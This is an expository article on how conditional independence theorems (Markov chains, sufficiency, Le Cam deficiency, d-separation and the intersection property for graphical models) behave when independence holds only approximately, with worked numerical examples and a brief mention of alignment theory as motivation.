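# Which conditional independence theorems still hold when independence is only approximate

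## Exact and approximate conditional independence

Two random variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probabilities of X. For example, shoe size and reading skill are correlated in a population that includes children, but nearly unrelated among people of the same age. Many theorems in probability, statistics and information theory show that if a few conditional independences hold exactly, another does too. Real distributions almost never satisfy the premises exactly, so anyone applying such a theorem needs to know how a small error in the premises affects the conclusion.

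Suppose a proof needs A to be independent of C given B, but a measured distribution violates this by 0.01 bits. The conclusion might be off by about 0.01 bits, which is negligible, or by a whole bit, which is all the information a yes-or-no variable can hold. Both happen, and it is hard to tell from the exact form of a theorem which to expect.

Alignment theory, the part of AI safety that looks for proofs about how AI systems represent the world and pursue goals, constantly faces this problem because its theorems about agents' concepts or the structure of their internal models tend to assume exact independences, which no learned model has. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's, such as a human's into an AI's. Their answer uses natural latents, which are hidden variables that meet an independence condition and a redundancy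 condition. They note that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate, so they include an error term in their theorems. The same problem arose earlier in programs that learn a graphical model from data (a graph whose missing links stand for independences). Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, points out that these programs work from independences that hold to a large degree but cannot be expected to hold exactly.

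### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is its average uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, give the example of a variable with four values of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the value. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and it is zero exactly when Y determines X.

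The simplest pair of variables on which to try these quantities is the noisy bit pair. X is a fair coin, and Y is a copy of X that comes out wrong with probability q. Someone who sees Y is left with the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability q, so H(X|Y) = h(q), where

h(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)).

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the drop in uncertainty, H(X) − H(X|Y), which here equals 1 − h(q).

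| Flip probability q | Uncertainty left about X (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Uncertainty left, divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.989 | 11.4 |

At q = 0.01, the copy is wrong one time in a hundred, but 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain, about eight times the flip probability. The ratio h(q)/q in the last column grows without limit as q shrinks because the curve of h is infinitely steep at zero, so no constant k satisfies h(q) ≤ kq for every q. A theorem can therefore lose only a constant factor when both sides of its bound are in bits, but lose more when one side is a probability of disagreement.

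Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who knows Z, averaged over the values of Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, so it is a natural measure of how far they are from conditional independence. It can be larger or smaller than I(X;Y). If X and Z are independent fair coin flips and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, then I(X;Y) is zero but I(X;Y|Z) is one bit. In the noisy bit pair, I(X;Y) is 0.919 bits, and setting Z equal to Y makes I(X;Y|Z) zero.

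Conditional mutual information is an average over the values of Z, so a value of 0.01 bits can describe either a rare but total dependence or a weak one that is always present. For example, X and Y might be independent fair coins 99% of the time and identical ones the remaining 1%, with Z indicating which. Or they might be fair coins that agree about 55.9% of the time whatever the value of Z.

Three variables A, B and C form a Markov chain A–B–C when I(A;C|B) = 0. One can produce such a chain by drawing A, then B from a distribution that depends only on A, then C from a distribution that depends only on B. Starting from C and working backwards also works. For example, if Z is a noisy copy of Y from the noisy bit pair, wrong with probability 0.01 independently of everything else, then X–Y–Z is a Markov chain. X and Z disagree with probability 0.0198 and share 0.860 bits of information, compared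 with 0.919 bits for X and Y, but their mutual information given Y is zero. Quantum systems can also form Markov chains, under a suitable version of the same condition.

### Distances between distributions

The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

D(P||Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)),

the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects Q while the truth is P. Take P to be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Then D(P||Q) is 0.0294 bits and D(Q||P) is 0.0290, so the order matters a little. Sometimes it matters completely. Compare the noisy bit pair at q = 0.01 with a perfect pair, in which Y always equals X. From perfect to noisy the divergence is 0.0145 bits; from noisy to perfect it is infinite, because the noisy pair sometimes produces a disagreement to which the perfect pair assigns probability zero.

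Total variation distance does not have this problem. It is half the sum of the differences |p(x) − q(x)| and always lies between 0 and 1. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) explains it as the greatest advantage any test can have in distinguishing P from Q after a single sample. It is 0.1 for the two coins and 0.01 for the perfect and noisy pairs.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. If d is the total variation distance between P and Q, then

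D(P||Q) ≥ (2/ln 2) d² ≈ 2.885 d².

For the two coins, the right-hand side is 0.0289 bits, just under the true value. Rearranged, the inequality bounds d by the square root of 0.347 times the divergence. A divergence of 0.01 bits therefore allows a total variation distance of up to 0.059, and cutting the divergence by a factor of 100 cuts this bound only by a factor of 10. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), the constant in Pinsker's inequality is optimal, and the smallest possible divergence is quadratic in the distance when the distance is small, so no proof can improve on the square root.

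Tulsiani uses the same square to show that any procedure for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε needs at least 8/(25ε²) tosses to be right at least nine times in ten on either coin. For ε = 0.01, that is 3,200 tosses. Weak dependences amount to few bits but take many samples to detect, so a researcher who reports that an independence "holds" in a data set has usually ruled out only the stronger violations.

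These distances bear on independence because conditional mutual information is a KL divergence. I(X;Y|Z) is the divergence from the true distribution of X, Y and Z to one that has the same distributions of Z, of X given Z and of Y given Z, but makes X and Y independent once Z is fixed. If a conditional independence premise fails by 0.01 bits, the true distribution is therefore within a total variation distance of 0.059 of one in which the premise holds exactly. The faint dependence described above, with agreement 55.9% of the time, is almost exactly at that limit, and the rare but total dependence is at a distance of 0.005.

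This suggests a quick way to prove robustness by moving to the neighbour, applying the exact theorem there, and moving back. The method works for theorems with one premise, though it weakens the bound. With two premises it can fail, because the change that makes one independence exact may break the other, and there may be no nearby distribution that satisfies both. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from theorems with several premises.

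### Grades of robustness

Kenig and Suciu (2022) define exact and approximate implication in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*. In an exact implication, if the conditional mutual informations in the premises are all zero, so is the one in the conclusion. In an approximate implication, the conditional mutual information in the conclusion is at most a fixed number λ times the sum of those in the premises. An approximate implication always yields the exact one, because the bound is zero when the premises are all zero. Deriving an approximate implication from an exact one is harder, and for some theorems it is impossible.

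The best outcome is a linear bound that is also dimension-free, meaning that λ does not grow with the number of values the variables can take. Kenig and Suciu give an example that takes two lines to prove. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C. The chain rule for mutual information splits what A shares with the pair (B, C) in two ways:

I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

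The last term is never negative, so I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), and λ = 1. If each premise fails by 0.01 bits, the conclusion fails by at most 0.02 bits, no matter how many values the variables can take.

A linear bound is of little use until its constant is known, and even then the constant may be too large to help. Kenig and Suciu prove that a linear bound exists whenever the exact implication follows from the Shannon inequalities alone. These are the basic rules that entropy never falls when another variable joins the set and that conditional mutual information is never negative. Their factor for n variables is (2ⁿ)!, or about 21 trillion for four variables. They call this very crude, and the largest factor they show to be necessary is 3, so the factor actually needed may be far smaller.

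The next group of results has slower rates, especially the square root. An argument that starts from premises in bits and concludes with a total variation distance will usually use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance by a constant times the square root of the divergence. To guarantee a distance of 0.01 this way, the premises have to hold to within about 0.0003 bits. Some implications lose the linear rate even when both sides are in bits.

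Then there are bounds that worsen with the number of values. The standard example concerns entropy itself. If two distributions on the same M values are at total variation distance d, with d no larger than 1 − 1/M, their entropies differ by at most

d log₂(M − 1) + h(d).

Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof of the bound, credits it to earlier work by Zhang, and shows a pair of distributions that attains it. One distribution puts all its weight on a single value, and the other moves a fraction d of that weight and spreads it evenly over the remaining values. With d = 0.01, the entropies can differ by 0.081 bits when M = 2, by 0.18 bits when M is about a thousand, and by more than one bit when M = 2¹⁰⁰, which is the number of possible lists of a hundred yes-or-no answers. On a countably infinite set of values, the distance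 alone does not bound the entropy difference.

Convergence with no known rate is weaker still. The error in the conclusion goes to zero as the errors in the premises do, but a user whose premises are off by 0.01 bits learns nothing definite about the conclusion. The worst case is failure, where the error in the conclusion stays above some fixed size even when the errors in the premises are arbitrarily small.

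### What compactness gives for free

For variables with a fixed, finite number of values, an exact implication that holds for every distribution on those values cannot fail outright when independence is only approximate. This follows from a standard argument in analysis.

Suppose a conditional independence theorem holds exactly for joint distributions on N combinations of values. Then for every tolerance c > 0 there is a threshold δ > 0 such that if the premise errors are below δ, the error in the conclusion is below c. Otherwise, for some c > 0, there would be a sequence of distributions whose premise errors shrink to zero while the error in the conclusion stays at c or more. Each distribution is a list of N non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, hence compact, so some subsequence converges to a distribution in the set. Every conditional mutual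 information is a sum and difference of entropies, and entropy is continuous on a finite set of values, which follows from a bound in Sason's paper. The premises therefore hold exactly at the limit, while the conclusion is still off by at least c, which contradicts the exact theorem.

This guarantee requires nothing beyond the exact theorem, but it is weak, because the proof is by contradiction and doesn't give a value for δ. The guarantee would still hold if the error in the conclusion shrank only like 1/log₂(1/ε), where ε is the error in the premises. A conclusion accurate to 0.01 bits would then need premises accurate to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ bits, which no experiment could check.

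The threshold also depends on N, which is often enormous. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples, the two observed variables are batches of 1,000 coin flips, so each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. If the number of values grows along the sequence, the limit need not be a distribution on a finite set, and the compactness argument fails. Kenig and Suciu cite an implication, due to Kaced and Romashchenko, that holds for every distribution but fails for certain limits of entropies. Distributions that approach such a limit satisfy the premises ever more closely while the conclusion stays false. By the compactness argument, this can happen only if the number of values keeps growing.

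Kenig and Suciu give a substitute bound that does not require a fixed number of values, provided the implication also holds in those limits. For every t > 0 there is a λ such that the error in the conclusion is at most λ times the summed premise errors plus t times the joint entropy of all the variables. A smaller t may need a far larger λ, and if the joint entropy is 1,000 bits, the second term alone allows an error of 10 bits at t = 0.01.

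Compactness also doesn't help with theorems that hold only when every combination of values has positive probability, a condition that textbooks on graphical models often treat as a formality. The strictly positive distributions do not form a closed set. In the noisy bit pair, for example, all four combinations of X and Y have positive probability for every q between 0 and 1, but two of them have probability zero at q = 0. A sequence of distributions that the theorem covers can therefore converge to one that it does not cover, so the compactness argument produces no contradiction at the limit. Kenig proved that this gap matters for the intersection rule, which holds for all strictly positive distributions: if A is independent of B given C, and of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. Kenig constructed strictly positive distributions on three variables with 16 values each for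 which both premise errors tend to zero while the error in the conclusion tends to one bit.

Requiring every combination to have at least some fixed probability η > 0 closes the gap. The distributions that meet this requirement form a closed set, so the compactness argument works again, with a threshold that now also depends on η. But η cannot exceed 1/N. In Kenig's example N is 4,096, so η is at most about 0.00024, and for variables the size of Wentworth and Lorell's batches of coin flips, η would be too small to be practical.

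## Classical Markov chains and approximately sufficient statistics

Markov chains are the easiest case, because the approximate version of the theorem is an equation. An exact chain A–B–C can be described by conditional independence or by zero conditional mutual information. *Approximate quantum Markov chains* (Sutter, 2018) gives a third equivalent description: C can be recovered from B alone, using a random rule that assigns to each value of B a distribution over the values of C, so that the resulting triple has the same joint distribution as the original. If any one of the three holds approximately, so do the others.

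### The nearest Markov chain

Take any joint distribution P of A, B and C. Keep A and B as they are, throw C away, and draw a new C from P(c|b), the distribution of C given B. The rebuilt triple has the distribution P(a,b)P(c|b), which is a Markov chain because the new C depends only on B. The divergence from the true distribution to the rebuilt one is

D(P_ABC || P_AB P_C|B) = Σ P(a,b,c) log₂ [ P(a,b,c) / (P(a,b) P(c|b)) ].

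Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P(b) gives P(a,c|b) / (P(a|b) P(c|b)). The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is I(A;C|B), the mutual information between A and C given B.

No other Markov chain is closer to P in this sense. Let Q be any chain, with distribution Q(a,b)Q(c|b). The ratio of P to Q is the ratio of P to the rebuilt distribution, times P(a,b)/Q(a,b), times P(c|b)/Q(c|b). Taking logarithms and averaging under P gives

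D(P||Q) = I(A;C|B) + D(P_AB||Q_AB) + Σ P(b) D(P_C|b || Q_C|b).

The last two terms are never negative, and both vanish when Q is the rebuilt distribution. The smallest divergence from P to any Markov chain therefore equals I(A;C|B). *Robustness of quantum Markov chains* (Ibinson, Linden and Winter, 2006) gives a similar proof, then shows that the equation fails for quantum systems, where the smallest divergence can be much larger than the conditional mutual information.

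For example, let A be a fair coin flip, B a written record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, and C a clerk's report. The clerk copies the record, except that 5% of the time they have seen the coin and report that instead. Here I(A;C|B) is 0.0168 bits. We can rebuild the report from the record alone by copying the record and flipping the result with probability 0.005, which is how often the clerk's report differs from the record. The rebuilt report sometimes contradicts a correct record, which the clerk never does. The total variation distance between the real and rebuilt joint distributions of (A, B, C) is 0.009, well below the upper bound of 0.076 given by Pinsker's inequality.

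The derivation doesn't use the number of values each variable can take, so the result is dimension-free. The rebuilding rule doesn't depend on A either. *Universal recovery map for approximate Markov chains* (Sutter, Fawzi and Renner, 2015) notes that when B is classical, the rule can be written down from the joint distribution of B and C. A rule fitted only to records and reports can therefore be used with any third variable, and its error is the conditional mutual information between that variable and the report, given the record.

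### What a summary loses

A statistic T is anything computed from the data X, such as an average or a count. It is sufficient for two candidate distributions P and Q if the data have the same distribution under both once T is known. The details that T leaves out then don't help to tell P from Q.

The divergence D(P||Q) measures the average evidence against Q, in bits, from one observation drawn from P. To see how much of it T keeps, write P(x) as P_T(t)P(x|t), where t is the value of T on x, and write Q(x) in the same way. Then

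D(P||Q) = D(P_T||Q_T) + Σ P_T(t) D(P_X|t || Q_X|t).

The sum on the right is the loss from keeping only T. It is also the error of a reconstruction. Suppose someone draws t from its true distribution P_T and then fills in the data using Q(x|t), which is what Bayes' rule gives under Q. Call the resulting distribution R, so that R(x) = P_T(t)Q(x|t). The ratio P(x)/R(x) is P(x|t)/Q(x|t), and averaging its logarithm under P gives the same sum as before. Hence

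D(P||Q) − D(P_T||Q_T) = D(P||R).

*Recovery map stability for the Data Processing Inequality* (Carlen and Vershynina, 2017) gives this derivation for strictly positive distributions on a finite set. The loss is zero exactly when T is sufficient, and by Pinsker's inequality a small loss implies that the reconstruction is close to P in total variation.

Suppose a coin is fair under Q, but under P it lands heads with probability 0.6 on the first toss and 0.7 on the second. Let T be the number of heads. The two tosses carry 0.148 bits of evidence against Q, and the count carries 0.132 bits. The missing 0.016 bits come from the order of the tosses when there is exactly one head. Under P, tails-then-heads has probability 0.28 and heads-then-tails 0.18, but the reconstruction gives each 0.23, an error of 0.05 in total variation. Someone who records only the count needs about 12% more pairs of tosses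 to collect the same average evidence.

If the coin did not drift, the count would be exactly sufficient, since all sequences with the same number of heads would be equally likely whatever the coin's bias. Such cases are unusual because, under mild conditions, only exponential families of distributions have sufficient statistics that stay the same size as the data grow.

The equation becomes an inequality if T is a noisy function of the data. The loss is then the divergence for the data and T jointly, which is at least the divergence for the data alone, so a small loss still guarantees a good reconstruction. *From asymptotic hypothesis testing to entropy inequalities* (2018) gives this inequality for any noisy map between finite sets.

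The result for Markov chains is a special case. Let the data be the triple (A, B, C), let T drop C, and let Q be the distribution in which A is independent of the pair (B, C). The evidence against Q is I(A;BC) before T drops C and I(A;B) afterwards. By the chain rule, the difference is I(A;C|B). So A–B–C is an approximate Markov chain when B is approximately sufficient for learning about A from B and C.

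### Le Cam's deficiency

In the 1960s the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced deficiency, which, unlike a loss in bits, measures how much worse a user's decisions will be. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) surveys the theory that grew out of it. An experiment in this theory is a family of distributions for an observation, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. Suppose the observation is the full data X in one experiment and only the statistic T in another. The deficiency of T relative to X is the smallest ε for which some random rule turns T into artificial data whose distribution is within total variation ε of that of X at every θ. The rule must be the same for all θ because the user doesn't know θ. *Universal recovery maps and approximate sufficiency of quantum relative entropy* (Junge, Renner and colleagues, 2015) defines approximate sufficiency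 by the quantum form of this condition.

Le Cam's theorem relates deficiency to risk, the expected loss from a decision. For losses between 0 and 1, the deficiency is at most ε exactly when, for every decision rule based on X, there is a rule based only on T whose risk is at most ε higher for every θ.

The proof of one direction is constructive. The user generates artificial data from T and applies the other rule to them. The expected loss changes by at most ε because the artificial data have nearly the right distribution.

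The converse is harder to prove. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives a short proof of a version that averages over a prior distribution on θ instead of taking the worst case. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a decision rule and the other picks a loss function. By assumption, for each loss function there is a rule based on T that does nearly as well as the rule based on X. The minimax theorem then gives a single rule that does nearly as well for all loss functions at once. When the decision is to report the value of X, a user who sees X reports it directly, and a user who sees T applies the single rule to generate artificial data. No loss function distinguishes the artificial data from the real data by more than ε, so their distributions are within ε in total variation.

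In the coin example, suppose θ has only two values, the drifting coin and the fair coin. If there is one head, the best rule chooses heads-then-tails 44.8% of the time, which is between the correct 50% for the fair coin and 39.1% for the drifting one. Both reconstructions are then within 0.026 of the true distributions, the smallest bound any rule can achieve. Ignoring the order of the tosses therefore raises the expected loss by at most 0.026 in any decision about which coin it is, when losses range from 0 to 1.

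The information lost, in bits, also bounds the deficiency, even if nothing else is known about the problem. If θ is given a prior distribution, the Markov chain result applies with θ, T and X in place of A, B and C. If reducing X to T loses 0.01 bits of information about θ, the joint distribution of θ and the artificial data is within 0.059 of the true one. That distance is the average over θ of the distance at each θ, so it bounds van Rooyen's version of the deficiency. The bound again doesn't depend on how many values θ and X can take. It doesn't limit the distance at the worst θ, because a prior can give very little weight to a value at which the reconstruction is poor.

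### Errors along a long chain

The same approach works for a sequence X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. Replace it with a Markov chain that has the same distribution for X₁ and the same distribution for each variable given the one before. The true probability of a sequence is a product in which each factor depends on the whole past, whereas in the chain each factor depends only on the previous variable. Taking the average logarithm of the ratio gives

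D(P||chain) = Σ I(X₁…Xₖ₋₁; Xₖ₊₁ | Xₖ), summed over k from 2 to n − 1.

Each term measures how much information the distant past adds about the next variable once the present is known. The errors add, with no constant and no interaction between steps.

Sutter describes a use for such chains in computational physics. If every term is small, one can store the joint distribution of the first pair of variables and a list of rules for generating the rest step by step. For 102 yes-or-no variables, a full table of probabilities has 2¹⁰² − 1 free entries, but the chain needs only 203 numbers.

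Suppose each of the 100 conditions in that sequence fails by 0.0001 bits. The total divergence is 0.01 bits, so the whole sequence is within 0.059 of a Markov chain in total variation. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each step instead gives distances of up to 0.0059, which add up to 0.59, a nearly useless bound. Errors in total variation also add along a chain, but taking a square root at every step makes the final bound grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square root. It is therefore better to work in bits for as long as possible and convert once at the end.

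The chain rule also explains where very small errors tend to come from. *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains* (Fawzi and Renner, 2014) points out that problems with many systems often start from a bound on a total. For example, given B, 1,000 variables together contain at most one bit of information about a yes-or-no variable C. The chain rule splits this information into 1,000 terms, one for each variable given B and the variables before it, so the average term is at most 0.001 bits. At least one variable must therefore be nearly independent of C given B and the variables before it.

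### The penalty for starting from total variation

Every argument so far has started from an error in bits. Often the premise is instead an error rate, such as "C is a copy of B 99% of the time". Error rates translate naturally into total variation distances, but converting those distances back to bits substantially weakens the bound.

Sutter mixes two distributions to show the problem. In the first, A is uniform over the integers 0 to d − 1, and B and C are copies of A, so the three variables form a Markov chain. In the second, A and B are independent and uniform over the same integers, and C = (A + B) mod d. B alone gives no information about A, but B and C together determine it, so I(A;C|B) = log₂ d.

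A mixture that draws from the Markov chain with probability 1 − δ and from the other distribution with probability δ is within total variation δ of the Markov chain. But for large d, its conditional mutual information is about δ log₂ d + h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The values for δ = 0.01 are as follows.

| Number of values d | Conditional mutual information (bits) |
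|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 |
| 1,024 | 0.180 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 1.08 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10.08 |

The variables in the last row are as large as the batches of 1,000 coin flips in Wentworth and Lorell's example. With probability 0.01, C provides about 1,000 bits of information about A that B lacks, which adds about 10 bits to the average. Conditional mutual information is the smallest divergence from a distribution to any Markov chain, so the divergence here is at least 10.08 bits for every chain, even though one chain is within 0.01 in total variation.

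The penalty can't be much larger than in this example. Suppose an operation on B rebuilds C so that the resulting triple is within total variation distance δ of the true one, with δ at most 1/2. Fawzi and Renner show that I(A;C|B) is then at most 8δ log₂ d plus a term that depends only on δ, where d is now the number of values of A. For δ = 0.01, the bound is 8.3 bits when A has 2¹⁰⁰ values, compared with 1.08 bits in the example. If A is a single bit, the bound is 0.36 bits, however many values B and C have. Since A and C can swap roles in the bound, the penalty can be large only when both have many values.

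Measuring the reconstruction error as a KL divergence removes the penalty if the reconstruction leaves B unchanged. The rebuilt triple is then a Markov chain, so the divergence from the true triple to the rebuilt one is at least I(A;C|B), and a small error implies approximate conditional independence. Sutter shows that this can fail if the operation may overwrite B. Let A be uniform over 2ⁿ values, and let B and C each equal A with probability one half and otherwise be random, independently of each other. The conditional mutual information is at least n/4 − log₂ 6 bits, or 247 bits for n = 1,000. Suppose an operation uses only B to produce a new B and C. With probability one quarter, it uses the old B for both. Otherwise, it uses the old B for one of them, chosen at random, and a fresh random value for the other. For large n, the divergence from the true triple to the result is at most about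 one bit.

Bits and total variation can differ greatly as measures of the same dependence because they correspond to different kinds of loss. Van Rooyen shows that mutual information is the reduction in expected loss for a forecaster whose loss is log₂(1/q) after giving probability q to what turns out to be true. That loss has no maximum, so a rare event can dominate the average. In the last row of the table, a forecaster of A who sees B but not C has an average loss 10.08 bits higher than one who sees both. If losses run from 0 to 1, the same missing information raises the average loss by at most 0.01. An assumption about the error rate is therefore enough for conclusions about bounded losses, but conclusions about entropies or code lengths for large variables require an assumption in bits.

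## Reading independences off a graph: directed graphs succeed, undirected graphs fail

A Markov chain is the simplest of the graphs statisticians use to represent conditional independence. Each node is a variable, and tracing the paths between nodes shows which further independences follow from the missing links. When the independences are exact, this works for directed graphs, and for undirected ones as long as every combination of values has positive probability. When the independences are only approximate, directed graphs still give a bound as good as the one for chains, but undirected graphs built in the usual way give none.

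### Directed graphs and d-separation

A Bayesian network is a directed graph in which no route along the arrows leads back to its start. The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it, and the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

A simple example has four yes-or-no variables: whether it rained, whether a neighbour is carrying an umbrella, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the lawn is wet. Arrows run from rain to umbrella, from rain to wet lawn, and from sprinkler to wet lawn. The umbrella and the sprinkler are independent, but they become dependent once we know the lawn is wet. If the neighbour then turns out to have an umbrella, rain probably explains the wet lawn, and the sprinkler is less likely to have run. If we also know whether it rained, the umbrella and the sprinkler are independent again.

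The d-separation rule generalises this reasoning. A path between two variables can run along arrows in either direction. A node where two arrows on the path meet head to head, like the wet lawn, blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of a node that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Any other node between the ends of the path blocks it if we know that node's value. If knowing Z blocks every path from X to Y, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph. The rule is also complete, meaning that every independence that follows from the graph can be derived with it.

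### The error bound for directed graphs

Suppose the true distribution P does not quite factorise. Let Q be the product of P's own conditional distributions, one for each variable given its parents, and let ε be the divergence D(P||Q). Every independence that d-separation gives then holds in P to within ε bits. The proof is short:

1. Q factorises along the graph, so X and Y are exactly independent given Z under Q.
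2. Ignoring the other variables cannot increase a divergence, so the distribution of X, Y and Z under P is within ε of their distribution under Q.
3. Under Q these three form a Markov chain X–Z–Y, and I(X;Y|Z) is the smallest divergence from P to any such chain. It is therefore at most ε.

The argument holds even when some probabilities are zero, and it does not depend on how many values each variable can take. No independence implied by the graph fails by more than ε, even though a graph with a hundred nodes can imply an enormous number of them.

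To calculate ε, put the variables in an order in which all arrows point forwards. The chain rule then gives

ε = Σ I(Xᵢ; earlier variables that are not parents of Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

In the lawn example, with the order rain, umbrella, sprinkler, lawn, two of these terms can be non-zero. Suppose the gardener sometimes checks the forecast, so the sprinkler shares 0.02 bits with rain and umbrella together, and the umbrella drips on the grass, so it provides 0.01 bits about the wet lawn beyond what rain and sprinkler provide. Then ε is 0.03 bits. The graph implies that umbrella and lawn are independent given rain. Neither term measures this independence directly, but it fails by at most 0.03 bits.

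Kenig proved the same bound in a different form in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021). The premises are the independences in the sum above, one per variable, and the error in any d-separated conclusion is at most the sum of their errors, so the factor λ in approximate implication is 1. Kenig's proof, an induction on the number of variables, is longer, but it uses only the Shannon inequalities and so applies to any function that satisfies them, whether or not it comes from a probability distribution. The factor can't be smaller, because if one variable has no links and all the others are fully linked to each other, the information that the lone variable shares with the rest is exactly the sum of the premise errors.

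Other sets of premises have larger error bounds. Kenig considers saturated independences, which mention every variable in the problem, and marginal ones, which have no conditioning variables. If premises of either kind imply that a group A is independent of a group B given C, the error is at most the sum of the premise errors times the number of variables in the smaller of A and B. That factor is at most n/2 for n variables. The earlier bounds used the product of the two group sizes, which can reach n²/4, so for 20 variables the worst-case factor has fallen from 100 to 10. The factor comes from using the chain rule to split the smaller group into single variables, each of which may contribute an error as large as the whole sum of premise errors. If either group has only one variable, the factor is again 1.

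### Undirected graphs and the intersection property

A Markov network is an undirected graph, usually built by linking every pair of variables except those that are independent given all the others. A set Z separates X from Y if every path between them passes through Z, and the graph then implies that X and Y are independent given Z.

For example, let A, B, C and D record whether each of four people has a cold. B, C and D share an office, and A meets only B. The graph links B, C and D to one another and A to B. It does not link A to C, because they are independent given B and D, or A to D, because they are independent given B and C. Every path from A to C or D passes through B, so the graph implies that A is independent of C and D together, given B.

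If every combination of values has positive probability and the pairwise independences are exact, every independence read off an undirected graph is correct. Kenig uses a graph of the same shape to show that this guarantee does not hold when the pairwise independences are only approximate.

The weak step is from the two missing links to the separator. It relies on the intersection property, the rule that X is independent of Y and W together if it is independent of each given the other. When the independences are exact, the premises give P(x|y,w) = P(x|w) and P(x|y,w) = P(x|y), so P(x|y) = P(x|w) for any values y and w that can occur together. If all pairs can occur together, these distributions are all the same, so X is independent of Y and W together.

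The argument can fail when some pairs are impossible. In the simplest counterexample, from *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), all three variables are the same coin flip. Y adds no information about X once W is known, and W adds none once Y is known, but Y and W together determine X. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) shows that three yes-or-no variables can violate the property only if four of their eight combinations have probability zero, in a pattern that makes Y and W determine each other.

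The exact theorem doesn't require every probability to be positive. We can draw a dot for each value of Y and each value of W, and connect two dots if the values can occur together. Boege explains that intersection holds for every X if the picture is in one piece, because P(x|y) = P(x|w) across each connection, so the conditional probability of x is the same at every dot. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) describes positivity, and a similar connectedness condition for continuous variables, as mild and satisfied by most distributions met in practice. That is reasonable for the exact theorem, but neither condition protects against failure when independence is only approximate.

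### Two noisy copies of one bit

To see why, let X be a fair coin, and let Y and W be copies of X, each wrong with probability q, with independent errors. When 0 < q < 1, all eight combinations of values have positive probability, so the exact theorem applies. By symmetry, the two premises fail by the same amount, I(X;Y|W) = I(X;W|Y).

| Flip probability q | Error in each premise (bits) | Error in the conclusion, I(X;YW) (bits) | Conclusion error divided by summed premise errors |
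|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.742 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.979 | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.998 | 53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.9998 | 393 |

As q shrinks, the premises get closer to holding, while the conclusion's error approaches the maximum possible for a single bit. The ratio in the last column grows without limit, so no constant λ can bound it. Kenig's larger counterexample also relies on three bits that nearly always agree.

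At q = 0.01, Y and W disagree 1.98% of the time. When they do, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given both copies, but someone who saw only W would be 99% sure of X. The divergence between these two beliefs is 2.33 bits, so the premise fails badly in these cases. Because they are rare, they add only 0.046 bits to the average divergence, which is 0.060 bits. An exact premise must hold even in cases this rare, and the exact proof depends entirely on them, since the two disagreeing pairs, each with probability 0.0099, are the only connections between the dots for 0 and the dots for 1.

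Suppose a graph-building program leaves out every link whose pairwise error is below 0.1 bits. At q = 0.01, it drops the links from X to Y and from X to W, which have errors of 0.06 bits. It also drops the link from Y to W, because the two copies are exactly independent given X. The finished graph has no links, which implies three independent coins, although any two variables agree at least 98% of the time. The true distribution is 1.84 bits away from three independent coins. A stricter threshold of 0.01 bits still gives an empty graph when the copies are wrong one time in a thousand.

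A similar mistake can happen when choosing predictors. Boege notes that the intersection property guarantees each variable a unique Markov boundary, the smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. For noisy copies, Y alone is nearly a Markov boundary for X, and so is W alone. A researcher who discards every predictor that adds less than 0.1 bits to the others will discard both. Discarding one predictor at a time and measuring again avoids this, because W provides 0.92 bits about X once Y is gone.

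Directed graphs avoid this problem in much the same way, because the formula for ε compares each variable with all the omitted earlier variables together. With the order Y, W, X, leaving out only the arrow from Y to X gives an ε of 0.06 bits and produces the chain Y → W → X, which is a good description. Leaving out both arrows into X gives an ε of 0.98 bits. The guarantee depends on measuring ε this way, so a causal discovery program that builds a directed graph by testing pairs can still go wrong.

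Undirected graphs also work when P is within divergence ε of some distribution that has all the graph's independences. The three-step proof then carries over unchanged, and every separator gives an independence that holds to within ε. But many small pairwise errors do not imply that P is close to such a distribution. One can also measure the errors at a few separators that split all the variables into two groups, and use those independences as saturated premises. Kenig's factor of at most n/2 then applies, as long as the rest of the derivation avoids the intersection property.

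### Rules for combining approximate graphs

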